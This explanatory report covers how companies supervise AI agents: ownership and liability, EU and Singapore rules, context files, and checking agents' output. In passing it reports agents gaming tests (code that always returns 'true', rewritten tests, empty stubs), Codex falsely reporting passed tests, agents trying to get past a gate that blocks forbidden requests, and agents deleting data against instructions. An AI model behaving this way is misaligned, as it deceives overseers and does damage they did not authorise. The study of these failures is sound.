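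Ferrazzi and Smith also cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, which found that people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed work came from an "AI employee" than when they believed it came from a chatbot. Srinivasan and Wei's comparison of agents to staff may help executives see that agents need managing, but it could also make the people checking the work less careful. Ferrazzi and Smith would keep the word "teammate" and attach clear standards to it. A company could also easily avoid the problem by calling agents "software."

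An employee's agent often works under the employee's own account and can do anything the employee can, which Levie calls "easy mode" in Latent Space's *Every Agent Needs a Box*. Access also gets harder to manage when an agent runs on its own and works with several people. Its creator needs to see what it is doing, but one of those people may be sharing documents with it that the creator has no right to read. Levie considers this unsolved. A more ordinary problem is that an agent that runs every night loses its supervisor when that employee changes jobs.

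### Federated supervision

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a mix of central and team oversight called federated supervision. Each functional team oversees its own agents, from monitoring to correction, within limits that the company sets centrally. The central platform enforces those limits, and agents can go into live use only through it. For the website with two hundred wrong prices, the platform team would control which systems the agent could write to and keep the logs, while the pricing team would decide what counts as a correct page and deal with anything unusual.

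The argument for spreading the work out comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisations. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety: a controller can keep a system within bounds only if it has enough different responses for the different disturbances it meets. Telukunta and colleagues turn this into a condition for supervising agents:

*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents)

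*V*(agents) is the variety of behaviour that needs supervising, *V*(human) is the variety that people can handle unaided, and *G* is the factor by which tools such as automatic sorting, summaries and alerts multiply *V*(human). Suppose that on its busiest night a group of agents produces 400 different situations that need a decision, and the supervisor can handle 20. The tools would have to multiply the supervisor's capacity by 20, by settling cases automatically or grouping similar ones. If an average night produces only 100 situations, a company that planned for the average would choose tools with a factor of 5 and be overwhelmed on the busiest night. Telukunta and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the peak and would block any new deployment that fails it.

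They also point out that better deployment tools make supervision harder. When anyone can launch an agent in minutes, the number of agents soon grows, and the number of possible interactions grows faster. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. This is a worst case because not every pair will share data, but a company that doubles its agents without adding supervisors has probably more than doubled what those supervisors need to understand.

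The condition is more useful as a way of thinking than as a calculation, because variety has no agreed unit and Telukunta and colleagues do not report a value of *G* measured in a real company. A manager could get much of the benefit by counting how many cases wait for a person on the worst night of the month and how long they wait.

The paper's evidence also doesn't test federated supervision against the alternatives. It classifies 62 documented agent failures and finds that weak supervision played some part in 69% of them but was the primary category in only two. That number is low partly because the method assigns each failure to the earliest point where a working control could have stopped it, usually the individual agent. AI models did the classifying, and the first author settled disagreements. The paper also scores 35 publicly described deployments, all of which fall in the lowest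 maturity band. But the score depends heavily on a company's weakest area and counts anything unpublished as missing, so it reflects what companies disclose as much as how they supervise their agents.

On paper, the proposal addresses the weaknesses of the simpler arrangements. The pricing team keeps its knowledge of prices, the platform keeps the passwords consistent, and neither has to do the other's job. To deal with the gaps between teams, the proposal sends the most serious alerts straight to an accountable executive and has the company measure supervisors' performance, including how quickly they respond to escalations. But every team still needs somebody with the time and skill to supervise, and the shortage of such people is what made a central team attractive.

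### How many companies have this in place

The most widely quoted figure is from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), in which 21% of respondents said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Nearly three-quarters planned to deploy such agents within two years, while 84% had not redesigned jobs around what AI can do. Deloitte sells advice on these matters. The survey is also more than a year old, so many of the planned agents will now be in use, and some companies may have improved their governance.

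In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 228 IT and security professionals who decides how agents log in and what they can access. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 28% named the security team as mainly responsible, 21% development or engineering, and 19% IT. Only 9% named the specialists who manage identities and access for human staff, and another 9% said no one was clearly responsible. The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for agents.

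In the survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, most respondents could name a team, though they named different ones. The survey therefore doesn't support the rest of the headline, "At most companies, nobody knows". Respondents were somewhat less certain about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended: 28% said security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% were unsure.

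These answers identify departments, but not the person who would stop an agent at night. They also come from one person at each company, so the survey could record a clear owner even if a security manager thought engineering was responsible and an engineer at the same company thought security was.

Two other results suggest that ownership is often weaker than it looks. Only 32% of respondents said their organisation could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, partly because many agents use an employee's identity or a shared account. An owner who can't tell which changes the agent made will struggle to correct them. Most companies also have agents they didn't know about, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, a survey sponsored by another security vendor. An unknown agent might be anything from a forgotten experiment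 to a program with access to payroll, but in either case it is unlikely to have an assigned owner.

### Who answers to the customer

Responsibility is simpler to assign outside the company. The lawyer and AI entrepreneur Sean Callagy recounts the best-known case, which concerns a chatbot, in International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business*.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after booking. When the airline refused the refund, Moffatt took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia and submitted screenshots of the conversation. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible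 for its own actions. It called the argument remarkable and rejected it, finding the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot tells customers.

The ruling has limited legal force because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions apply only to the parties involved. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an agent might have issued the refund itself. That difference probably doesn't help the company, because it would have had to give the agent access to its payment system.

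Liability is harder to determine when an agent goes beyond its task. Callagy relates *Moffatt* to the old legal principle that whoever acts through another acts personally, which covers what the agent does within the job it was given. An overeager agent steps outside what its user authorised, and *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a company could escape liability on that ground. A customer who lost money would have little sympathy for the argument. Callagy advises businesses to write down what a system may do alone and to keep a dated record of its instructions, which would at least show what the company had asked for.

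Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the data company Archive360, tells ITPro that a supplier may be partly responsible for a defect, but that a company can't blame its supplier for an agent that the company itself let into its systems. PocketOS's customers would presumably have agreed, since they had contracts with PocketOS, whatever Railway or Cursor had done.

Levie expects the person who creates an agent to carry much of the liability for what it does. In *Moffatt*, however, the tribunal held the airline liable to the customer and did not need to decide which employee had set up the chatbot. The company can still decide to discipline that employee, but whether it should depends on what the employee could have prevented.

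### The EU and Singapore rules

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating who does the supervising inside the company. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that its overseers can interpret its output, override it and stop it.

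These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many company agents fall outside that category. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, including recruitment and access to education. An agent that screens job applications overnight would therefore normally need a trained overseer with authority to step in, but one that rewrites the company's website normally wouldn't.

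The duties are not yet in force, even for high-risk systems. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to a delay, so the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Some recent writing, including *The CASE Framework*, still gives the original date of August 2026.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight rules suit agents, because companies use agents to get work done with little human involvement. A stop button is of little use at night if the trained overseer works only during the day. They also note that the Act divides duties among the company that makes the model, the one that builds the agent and the one that uses it, and that each knows things the others don't. The company using the agent can't easily oversee behaviour that depends on a model it has never been able to examine.

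Singapore's IMDA published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Besides the approval checkpoints and audits of human oversight described earlier, it recommends that companies allocate responsibility clearly, both among their own staff and between themselves and their suppliers. The framework covers ordinary business agents that the EU's high-risk rules leave out, but it does not itself penalize companies that ignore it.

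Tech Edition's *Deloitte report highlights rapid growth of agentic and physical AI in Singapore* reports that 14% of Singapore leaders in Deloitte's survey said they had mature governance for agents, against 21% worldwide. Deloitte collected the answers months before IMDA published the framework, so they can't show whether the framework has helped.

### Is a named owner enough?

A common recommendation is to assign each agent to one named person. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make tells ITPro. Naming a person is better than naming a department because the night-shift engineer knows whom to call, and that person has a reason to notice problems such as an out-of-date price list.

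But an owner needs time to check the agent's decisions. If the agent makes 300 overnight and the owner has an hour in the morning to review them, that leaves 12 seconds for each. Wilczek warns that an employee with a long queue and little explanation will click through it, and then take the blame for choices they had no real chance to challenge. In that case, naming an owner protects the company's managers but not its customers.

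Authority is just as important. In ITPro's article, ownership requires the power to change or suspend the workflow. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, adds that the person must be able to stop the agent without penalty, because otherwise nobody will do it. The incentives favor leaving the agent running. If the owner of an order-processing agent halts it on a false alarm, everyone can see the delayed orders in the morning, but if the alarm was real, nobody can be sure that halting it prevented any damage.

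The owner also needs a reliable way to stop the agent. Only 29% of respondents to the January survey were very confident that they could quickly cut off an agent's access if it misbehaved, and another 35% were moderately confident. When Summer Yue wanted to stop the OpenClaw agent, she couldn't do it from her phone and had to run to the computer, even though she had full authority over the inbox.

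Supervisors' knowledge is slower to disappear and harder to replace. Fern Halper, an industry analyst quoted by TechTarget, describes call centres where AI agents take the routine calls and people get only the exceptions. Junior staff used to learn the process from routine calls. Without them, future supervisors may lack the experience to recognise a bad answer. Halper's claim comes without measurements, and a company could still give trainees some routine work, but supervision could plausibly weaken this way while the organisation chart stays the same.

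Wilczek says accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for its design, and an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision they could realistically make. If the website agent publishes two hundred wrong prices, the executive who let it publish without a price check bears more responsibility than the engineer who had an hour to read two hundred pages. A single workflow can contain several such decisions. In ITPro's example, an invoice agent settles small discrepancies itself and sends unusual cases to a person, while a change to a supplier's bank details goes through a separate check that the agent doesn't control.

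A company can run drills to test whether the owners of its agents are able to intervene. Telukunta and colleagues recommend quarterly drills in which people override or shut down agents and record how long it takes. For agents that work at night, a useful drill would take place at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, while the named owner is on holiday.

Some companies ask less of an agent's owner by making the agent wait for approval. Cognizant, an IT services company, builds its internal agents so that they can't proceed with a transaction that has legal, regulatory or ethical implications until a person approves it. This works even while the owner is asleep, though the owner may wake up to a long list of transactions and little time to read them.

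## How do teams give agents the context they need?

Many of the mistakes agents make overnight come from problems in the text they were working from. Sometimes information is missing, as when the agent that deleted 48,218 files had not been told about the Windows junctions. Information can also be out of date, like an old price list, or get lost. Summer Yue believed an agent had lost its instruction to wait before deleting email. Context engineering means choosing what text an agent is given at each step and correcting it when it turns out to be wrong.

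Software teams keep much of this material in a context file, a plain-text file usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file typically explains how to run the tests, where the main parts of the code are and which conventions to follow.

### A rule that stops working

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context. In an example from Thoughtworks, a project has a rule about session tokens, the strings that keep a user logged in. The agent must store them in httpOnly cookies, which scripts can't read, and never in localStorage, an area of the browser that any script on the page can read.

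At first, the rule against storing login tokens in localStorage is nearly the only instruction in the context, and the agent follows it easily. Then someone asks how login currently works. The agent loads a long security guide, searches the code for "localStorage", opens two files and adds a failing test log to the conversation. Later in the same session, it builds a "remember me" checkbox and writes the token to localStorage. The rule is still in the transcript, but it is now a small part of a long text and no longer affects the code.

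Thoughtworks calls this context rot. Yue suspected that the software had removed text, but here it hasn't removed anything. A model that can take in more text would still have this problem, because the rule already fitted.

The example is an illustration, but McMillan (2026) measured something similar in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. McMillan told Claude Code to begin every function, a named block of code, with a fixed comment. In the main tests, it did so in roughly 60% to 68% of functions. The odds of compliance fell by 5.6% on average with each further function in a session. If the decline were steady, an agent that complied 65% of the time at the start would comply about 51% of the time ten functions later. But much of the drop came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. The finding needs repeating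 because McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, which came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model.

The same experiment tested some common advice about writing these files. Length (from 25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule and splitting the text across several files made no detectable difference to whether agents followed the rule. Cutting a context file from 300 lines to 100 therefore probably won't make an agent follow it more reliably. The material that accumulates during the session may matter more.

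### Keeping the context short

Thoughtworks says context piles up when agents read an entire guide to answer one question, or search through code in the same session as the main work.

A short index file lets an agent find what it needs in a long guide without reading the whole thing. In Thoughtworks' example, an agent loads all 6,000 lines of a document on business workflows to answer a single policy question, until the team splits the document into small files and writes an index that points to them. To find the exception policy for a stuck approval, the agent then opens five files in turn: the index, the approval workflow, its escalation rules, the table of deadlines and the policy itself. It reads a few hundred lines in total and doesn't open the material on appeals and vendor management.

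An index helps only if the agent looks things up. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites an earlier study in which agents rarely consulted a project's contribution rules on their own. A rule that applies to every task is safer in the text that loads at the start.

The harness can also load rules based on which files the agent is working on. Another Thoughtworks article suggests loading database rules only when the agent touches the files that define the database's structure. Claude Code can do this by folder. For example, it reads an instruction file in the tests folder when the agent starts working there. A team could put the session-token rule in the login folder so that it loads when the agent starts editing login code, however long the session has run. But somebody has to predict where the rule will matter. If the "remember me" checkbox belongs to a settings page in another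 folder, the rule may never load.

Searching is harder to avoid, because an agent has to find out how login works before changing it. Thoughtworks gives that job to a subagent with its own context. The subagent searches for "localStorage", opens the relevant files and reads the failing test log. It then returns a short summary saying that the project already uses httpOnly cookies and has a function for setting them. The main agent receives only this summary, not the search results, so the cookie rule remains prominent in its context. However, the main agent can't tell what the summary leaves out. If the subagent overlooked a second place where the code stores tokens, a supervisor would have to examine the subagent's log to find out.

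Jobs that run for days need a record outside the agent's context. Suppose a team tells an agent midway to drop an invoice export and deliver only the change to session tokens. When the software later summarises the job's history, the summary may preserve the original plan better than the correction, and the agent may report the wrong job as finished. Thoughtworks advises writing every change to the plan in a file that the next session will read. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team* suggests keeping a file called PLAN.md with the code.

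Clement Pang built Intent, an open-source system for running many agents. According to *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski's (2026) notes from a November event, Pang gives agents a shared specification that they can read, search and edit as work progresses. On long jobs, an agent can also brief a new one and then stop, before its own history needs summarising. Shared editing saves people work, but if one agent misunderstands something, its edit can become an instruction to all the others.

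### When the file is wrong

All of these techniques give the agent text that may be out of date. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 statements written for agents about where files and folders are in 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% for READMEs, the equivalent files for human readers. Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were less reliable. Of 184 such rules, the code already violated 33 when they were written, and nearly all of those violations remained. Such rules often describe the design a team wants, which may differ from the actual code.

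Many teams write an agent's configuration file once and leave it unchanged. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of 6,145 such files had exactly one commit, or saved version. But the median file was only about four months old, so some had little time to become outdated.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file. They built 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

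Xu and Wu attribute this to how the harness delivers the two sources. It gives the model the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less weight as a defence against prompt injection, but this training also gives an outdated instruction priority over the current code.

The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% when the user's own instruction file included one sentence directing the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report each conflict. However, the documentation was the outdated source in every project Xu and Wu built. If a rule describes a design the team is still working towards, an agent following that instruction would copy the old violations. The reports are useful either way, because a person can then decide whether to correct the documentation or the code.

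Some stale instructions cause problems that never show in the finished work. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a real test command that pointed to a folder the developers had moved. The command found no tests, but the agents passed its output through a second program that finished normally, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own repair tested nothing.

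The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug, though Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the study's 732 runs. The prompt asked only for a bug fix, so agents might do better if also told to maintain the file. An owner who reads only the final reports would usually miss the problem, because agents mentioned the outdated instruction in their reports in just 21 of the 133 runs where they acted on one.

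Software can detect some of these faults before work starts. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes on at least two occasions. The code looked correct, and the errors appeared only in testing. At the start of a session, a detector now compares recent changes with a list of which document covers which part of the code, and warns the agent if the code has changed but the document hasn't.

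### Turning a correction into a rule

Suppose a reviewer finds one morning that an agent has stored a session token in localStorage. To keep the next agent from repeating the mistake, the reviewer has to work out whether the rule against it was missing, outdated or ignored.

If the rule was missing, the reviewer proposes a new line in the context file. Thoughtworks recommends that a colleague review the line like code. Every rule should have a specific reason, such as a past failure or a security requirement, because unnecessary rules distract the model from the others. If the agent had the rule and ignored it, repeating it more forcefully is unlikely to help much, as Jason Lemkin found with Replit's agent. Thoughtworks would turn the rule into an automatic check that rejects any code storing a token in localStorage. As models improve, the team should remove rules the models no longer need.

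Ghimire and Damian describe research by Cai and colleagues, who surveyed 99 practitioners and found that they changed their agents' rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding something the agent must not do. Cai and colleagues also examined 160 rule updates and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterwards. The updates may have helped, or reviewers may have been watching for those errors more closely. The rule files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions.

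Someone has to be responsible for this work. In OpenAI's guide, agents draft routine documentation, such as file summaries, while engineers set the structure and standards, explain the reasons behind decisions and review the important documents. Shrivu similarly gives each instruction file an owner who knows the product. Xu and Wu suggest that teams use the conflicts their agents report to correct the file, which would give its owner a list to start from.

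Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, automates more of the process. Its in-house agent, Junior, has a shared memory that collects information automatically and supplies relevant entries with every prompt. Co-founder David Cramer says this makes the agent noticeably more economical. But the memory is permanent, so the old version of a procedure that changed in June could still turn up as guidance in December unless someone removes it.

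### Outside software

A programmer's agent can check its context file against the code and run the tests, but an agent handling refunds may have no equivalent source to check. The written policy might be in one system and the customer's contract in another, while a manager remembers the exceptions.

Aaron Levie of Box, who considers supplying this context part of the agent deployer's job, told the technology publisher O'Reilly that people pick up context without effort. They know who their colleagues are and what they do, and they remember the meeting where a team changed its strategy, even if nobody has written the decision down yet. Levie compares an agent to an expert new employee who arrived one second ago and needs all the relevant information within five seconds, a kind of worker companies have never designed their procedures for.

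Levie estimates that 99% of knowledge work has no equivalent of AGENTS.md. If a company's data sits in 50 systems without a structure that agents can use, the success of each run depends on whether the agent happens to find the right record. Connecting the agent to all 50 doesn't solve this, because it still has to choose between them, and too much context can confuse it. The interviewer had a smaller version of this problem at O'Reilly, where a task that looked perfect for an agent turned out to need data from four systems and help from whoever knew where the data was.

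The 99% is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but any company that wants to leave such an agent running overnight faces the underlying problem. During the day, an employee can ask a colleague which of two discount policies applies. An agent can make that choice at 2 a.m. only if somebody has already written down the answer and marked the other policy as obsolete.

Levie expects a decade of work on companies' data systems. In the meantime, a company could start with one process and have the people who do it record the exceptions they handle and where they look up each fact. Those notes would also need an owner to update them, because exceptions that managers grant in conversation won't be added automatically.

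### Do context files improve results?

Controlled tests on programming tasks have found little benefit from context files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 438 tasks from two sets, with and without a context file written by an AI model. On 138 of the tasks, they also tested the file written by the project's developers. Compared with no file, the AI-written files lowered success by 0.5 and 2 percentage points on the two sets, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones. The AI-written files also raised costs by 20% or more, as agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

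The agents did take the files into account. They used uv, a programming tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Many files also contain an overview of the project, but agents with an overview reached the relevant code no sooner than agents without one.

Those files loaded in full at the start, but *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also tested files that the agent could open on demand. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs without context, 56% with the file always loaded and 56% with files on demand. For Codex the figures were 59%, 57% and 53%. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had generally designed or connected something badly, which no fact in the file would have prevented. But with only 17 tasks, the experiment had just a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

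Context seemed to change how Claude worked in one project. The project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and with that warning Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. The result comes from only five tasks, so it could be due to chance, but without the warning an agent would have to waste time learning that the tests are slow.

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a clearer gain. Guidance refined through trial tasks raised the share of issues resolved by 7.5 percentage points, almost entirely because agents produced a usable change more often. Among the changes the benchmark could evaluate, the success rate was about the same with or without the guidance.

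A file can also make results worse. Dhuri gave four agents a 278-word rules file containing two rules that unintentionally conflicted. One was to do exactly what the task asked, and the other was to require an idempotency key, a label that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, on certain kinds of request. Codex added the requirement where the tasks hadn't mentioned it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed because they followed the same reading of the rules. Dhuri accepts that this reading was defensible.

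All of these experiments used programming tasks, where an agent can learn much of what it needs from the code. They provide little evidence about a refund agent whose spending limit exists only in a policy document, because even a highly skilled agent would have to be told the limit. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to instructions that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere, such as an unusual convention. That advice fits the evidence better than having a model generate a general description of the project.

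### Instructions are not limits

Dhuri also tested whether a rules file keeps agents from taking forbidden actions. Three agents faced situations such as a service refusing a request when a prohibited route would have completed the job. A gate, a program with no AI model in it, stood between the agent and the service and blocked prohibited requests. In 90 runs with the gate, agents tried to get past it five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate stopped every attempt. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file made them less frequent, and because of a setup mistake, Dhuri never tested the file without the gate. But the two attempts made with the file show that having a rule in the context doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it.

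GitLab's *Governing and scaling* draws the same distinction for companies that run agents across many teams, between limits that the workflow enforces, which hold up under load, and limits that depend on the agent following directions, which may fail in an unfamiliar situation. GitLab sells software for managing such workflows, but Sentry reached a similar conclusion with its own agent, Junior. Sentry's code rejects Junior's tool calls if they skip a required step in a core procedure, and passwords are kept where the agent never sees them. Thoughtworks applies the principle to an agent that only answers questions about code, giving it tools that can only read files rather than relying on an instruction not to change them.

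## How is an agent's output checked before it is used?

An agent that stays within its permissions can still write a faulty program or promise a customer the wrong refund, so the company has to check the result before relying on it. Companies usually run quick automated checks on everything and have people review only what those checks can't settle.

Suppose an online shop has an agent rewrite the code that calculates delivery charges. Fixed tests first check that a 2 kg parcel to Spain costs €6 and that no charge is negative. A second agent then reads the change and might notice that it drops the surcharge for islands. Next, a program runs last month's 10,000 orders through the old and new code and lists every order where the charges differ. In the morning, an engineer reads that list and only the riskiest part of the change.

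### Tests and rules

A fixed test gives a program a known input and compares the result with an answer written in advance. Rules can check other kinds of output, for example by rejecting a refund above €200 or an invoice whose lines don't add up. Tests and rules are fast and give the same result every time, so the harness can run them after each attempt and return any failures to the agent. The agent can often fix its mistakes overnight, without waiting for a person.

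Tests are a weak check when passing them is easier than doing the job. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recalls that agents soon began taking shortcuts, such as writing code that returns "true" whatever it is given. That code would pass a test that enters a valid password and expects "true", but it would also accept a wrong password. When the tests are stored with the code, an agent can also rewrite a test to match its faulty program. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, so McCarthy's team put some tests where the agents couldn't access them.

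### StrongDM's factory without code review

McCarthy is co-founder and technology chief of StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access a company's systems. In July 2025 he and two colleagues started a software factory there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. People supply a specification and a set of scenarios. Agents write the code, run it against the scenarios and revise it until the results are good enough.

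A scenario is a story about a user from beginning to end. For example, a manager might remove a contractor from a project, after which the contractor can no longer open the project's files but everyone else can. StrongDM often keeps scenarios outside the codebase so that the agents writing the code can't see them. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but works well for traditional software.

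Much of StrongDM's software itself contains agents, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time it runs. The team therefore replaced pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction, which is the fraction of all scenario runs that an AI model judges would probably satisfy the user. If 50 scenarios run 20 times each and the model accepts 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%.

Running many scenarios against live services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so StrongDM built working copies of six services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies without hitting usage limits or paying for each request. It can also test failures that it wouldn't want to cause on a real system.

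Several kinds of fault could still get through. The 30 bad runs in the example could include all 20 runs of the contractor scenario, so a product with a serious security hole could still score 97%. A minimum score for each scenario would expose the problem, though McCarthy doesn't mention one. Agents could also misunderstand how Okta treats an expired login and build the mistake into their copy of it. Code that relies on that mistake would pass every scenario but fail with real customers. Scenarios also miss faults that don't show in a program's behaviour, such as a password saved in a log file, and they can't cover situations that nobody thought of.

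The AI judge can also be wrong. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI judge will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression. Hidden scenarios wouldn't protect against the problem, because an agent can learn what kind of answer the judge rates highly without seeing the scenarios.

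Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the design makes it hard to trace a failure to a responsible person, because no human reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copy. StrongDM says humans define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle. Both can be true if people outline the scenarios and models write them out in detail, and McCarthy's post does show a tool for curating synthetic scenarios. In that case, people are responsible for choosing what to test, but nobody has confirmed that each test checks what they meant. McCarthy explains how the factory works but gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so his account doesn't show how well it works.

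### Factories that keep human review

Shrivu's factory, by contrast, keeps human review at certain stages. Shrivu counts the off-ramps, or requests that go back to an engineer, at each stage. If 100 requests enter in a month and 8 drop out at design, 22 at testing and 5 at release, the factory has handled 65% of the requests, and testing is the obvious stage to improve.

An off-ramp happens only when someone or something notices a problem. A faulty change that passes every stage counts as a success, so a company could lower its off-ramp rate by weakening its tests. One remedy is to have an engineer review a few randomly chosen finished requests each month, as thoroughly as if a new colleague had written the code.

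Shrivu and StrongDM both want automated tests to check agents' work, but StrongDM has no human reviewers. Shrivu wants agents to be able to tell, without human help, whether a proposed change breaks the service, and thinks companies should rebuild parts of an old system that make this impossible. Shrivu also asks teams to write down what agents can't validate, so human reviewers know where to look.

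They also disagree about how to start a new product. StrongDM's team adopted its "hands off" rule in the first hour of its first day. Shrivu advises an engineer to work alongside an agent on the first 3,000 to 10,000 lines, perhaps for one to three weeks, because a factory works best when it has existing patterns to match. In Shrivu's experience, projects that went into the factory too early became bloated and hard to understand. Human review is probably most useful at this early stage, since agents will copy the patterns set by the first code.

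### Checking against an original

An agent's work is much easier to check when it is supposed to behave exactly like something that already exists. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it rewritten in Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors Bun's users kept running into. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 agents at a time translated all the Zig code in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied the model.

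The change added about a million lines, far too many for one person to read closely in that time. Sumner read a lot of it next to the original but relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. These run JavaScript programs through Bun and check the output, so they work regardless of the language Bun itself is written in. Willison (2026) notes that they could therefore act as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of the product must pass. On one Linux system, the suite made 1,386,826 checks.

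In the first full run on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming by hand that the tests were really running. This check was sensible because some agents, when Sumner asked them earlier in the project to get the code to compile, had replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins.

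A team checking a rewritten program can also use the original to settle questions that no specification covers. For example, when a certain type of text file ended in half a character, the original Zig version of Bun ignored the stray byte, while the Rust version crashed. Users already depended on the old behaviour, so the team restored it without having to debate which was right.

That crash was one of 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line added a file to a list as part of a check. Rust leaves this type of check out of the finished version of a program, so the file was never added and a feature broke, although it still worked in the developers' test version. In another case, an agent left a placeholder number in the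 code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Large projects hit the new limit, which presumably no test was big enough to reach.

Nineteen is a small number for a rewrite of this size, but a million checks did not catch them. The original code can also be wrong. The lower limit exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

Bun's results don't carry over to most of what agents build, because a new feature has no earlier version to test against. Companies can sometimes create a reference from their own records. For example, before an agent settles invoices on its own, it could process last quarter's invoices, and someone could review each one where its decision differs from the employee's. Some of those differences will be the employee's mistakes.

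### Agents reviewing agents

Besides running tests, Sumner had at least two other agents review the code each agent wrote. The writing agent had the original file, the plan and its own reasoning, but the reviewers received only the diff (the list of changed lines) and instructions to assume that the code was wrong and work out how. Another agent then made the corrections.

In one case, the new code sent another piece of software a request to close a connection, then immediately freed the memory holding that connection. The other software closes connections a moment after the request, so it would have used the memory after it was freed, then freed it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but the reviewer spotted the fault from the diff alone.

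Sumner keeps the reviewer separate from the author on the grounds that people who write code want it accepted and agents show the same bias. A reviewer that has read the author's explanation may also accept a bad argument along with the code. But a reviewer that doesn't know the purpose of a change can't always tell a deliberate decision from a mistake. This matters less in a translation, where the purpose is always to match the original. Sumner describes three of the bugs that these reviewers caught but doesn't compare them with reviewers who had seen the author's explanation, so it is plausible, but not measured, that withholding it helps.

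A reviewer that starts with a fresh context may still run on the same model as the agent, and models tend to favour their own work. If a company asks such a reviewer to choose between the agent's draft and an employee's, it may therefore get the worse one.

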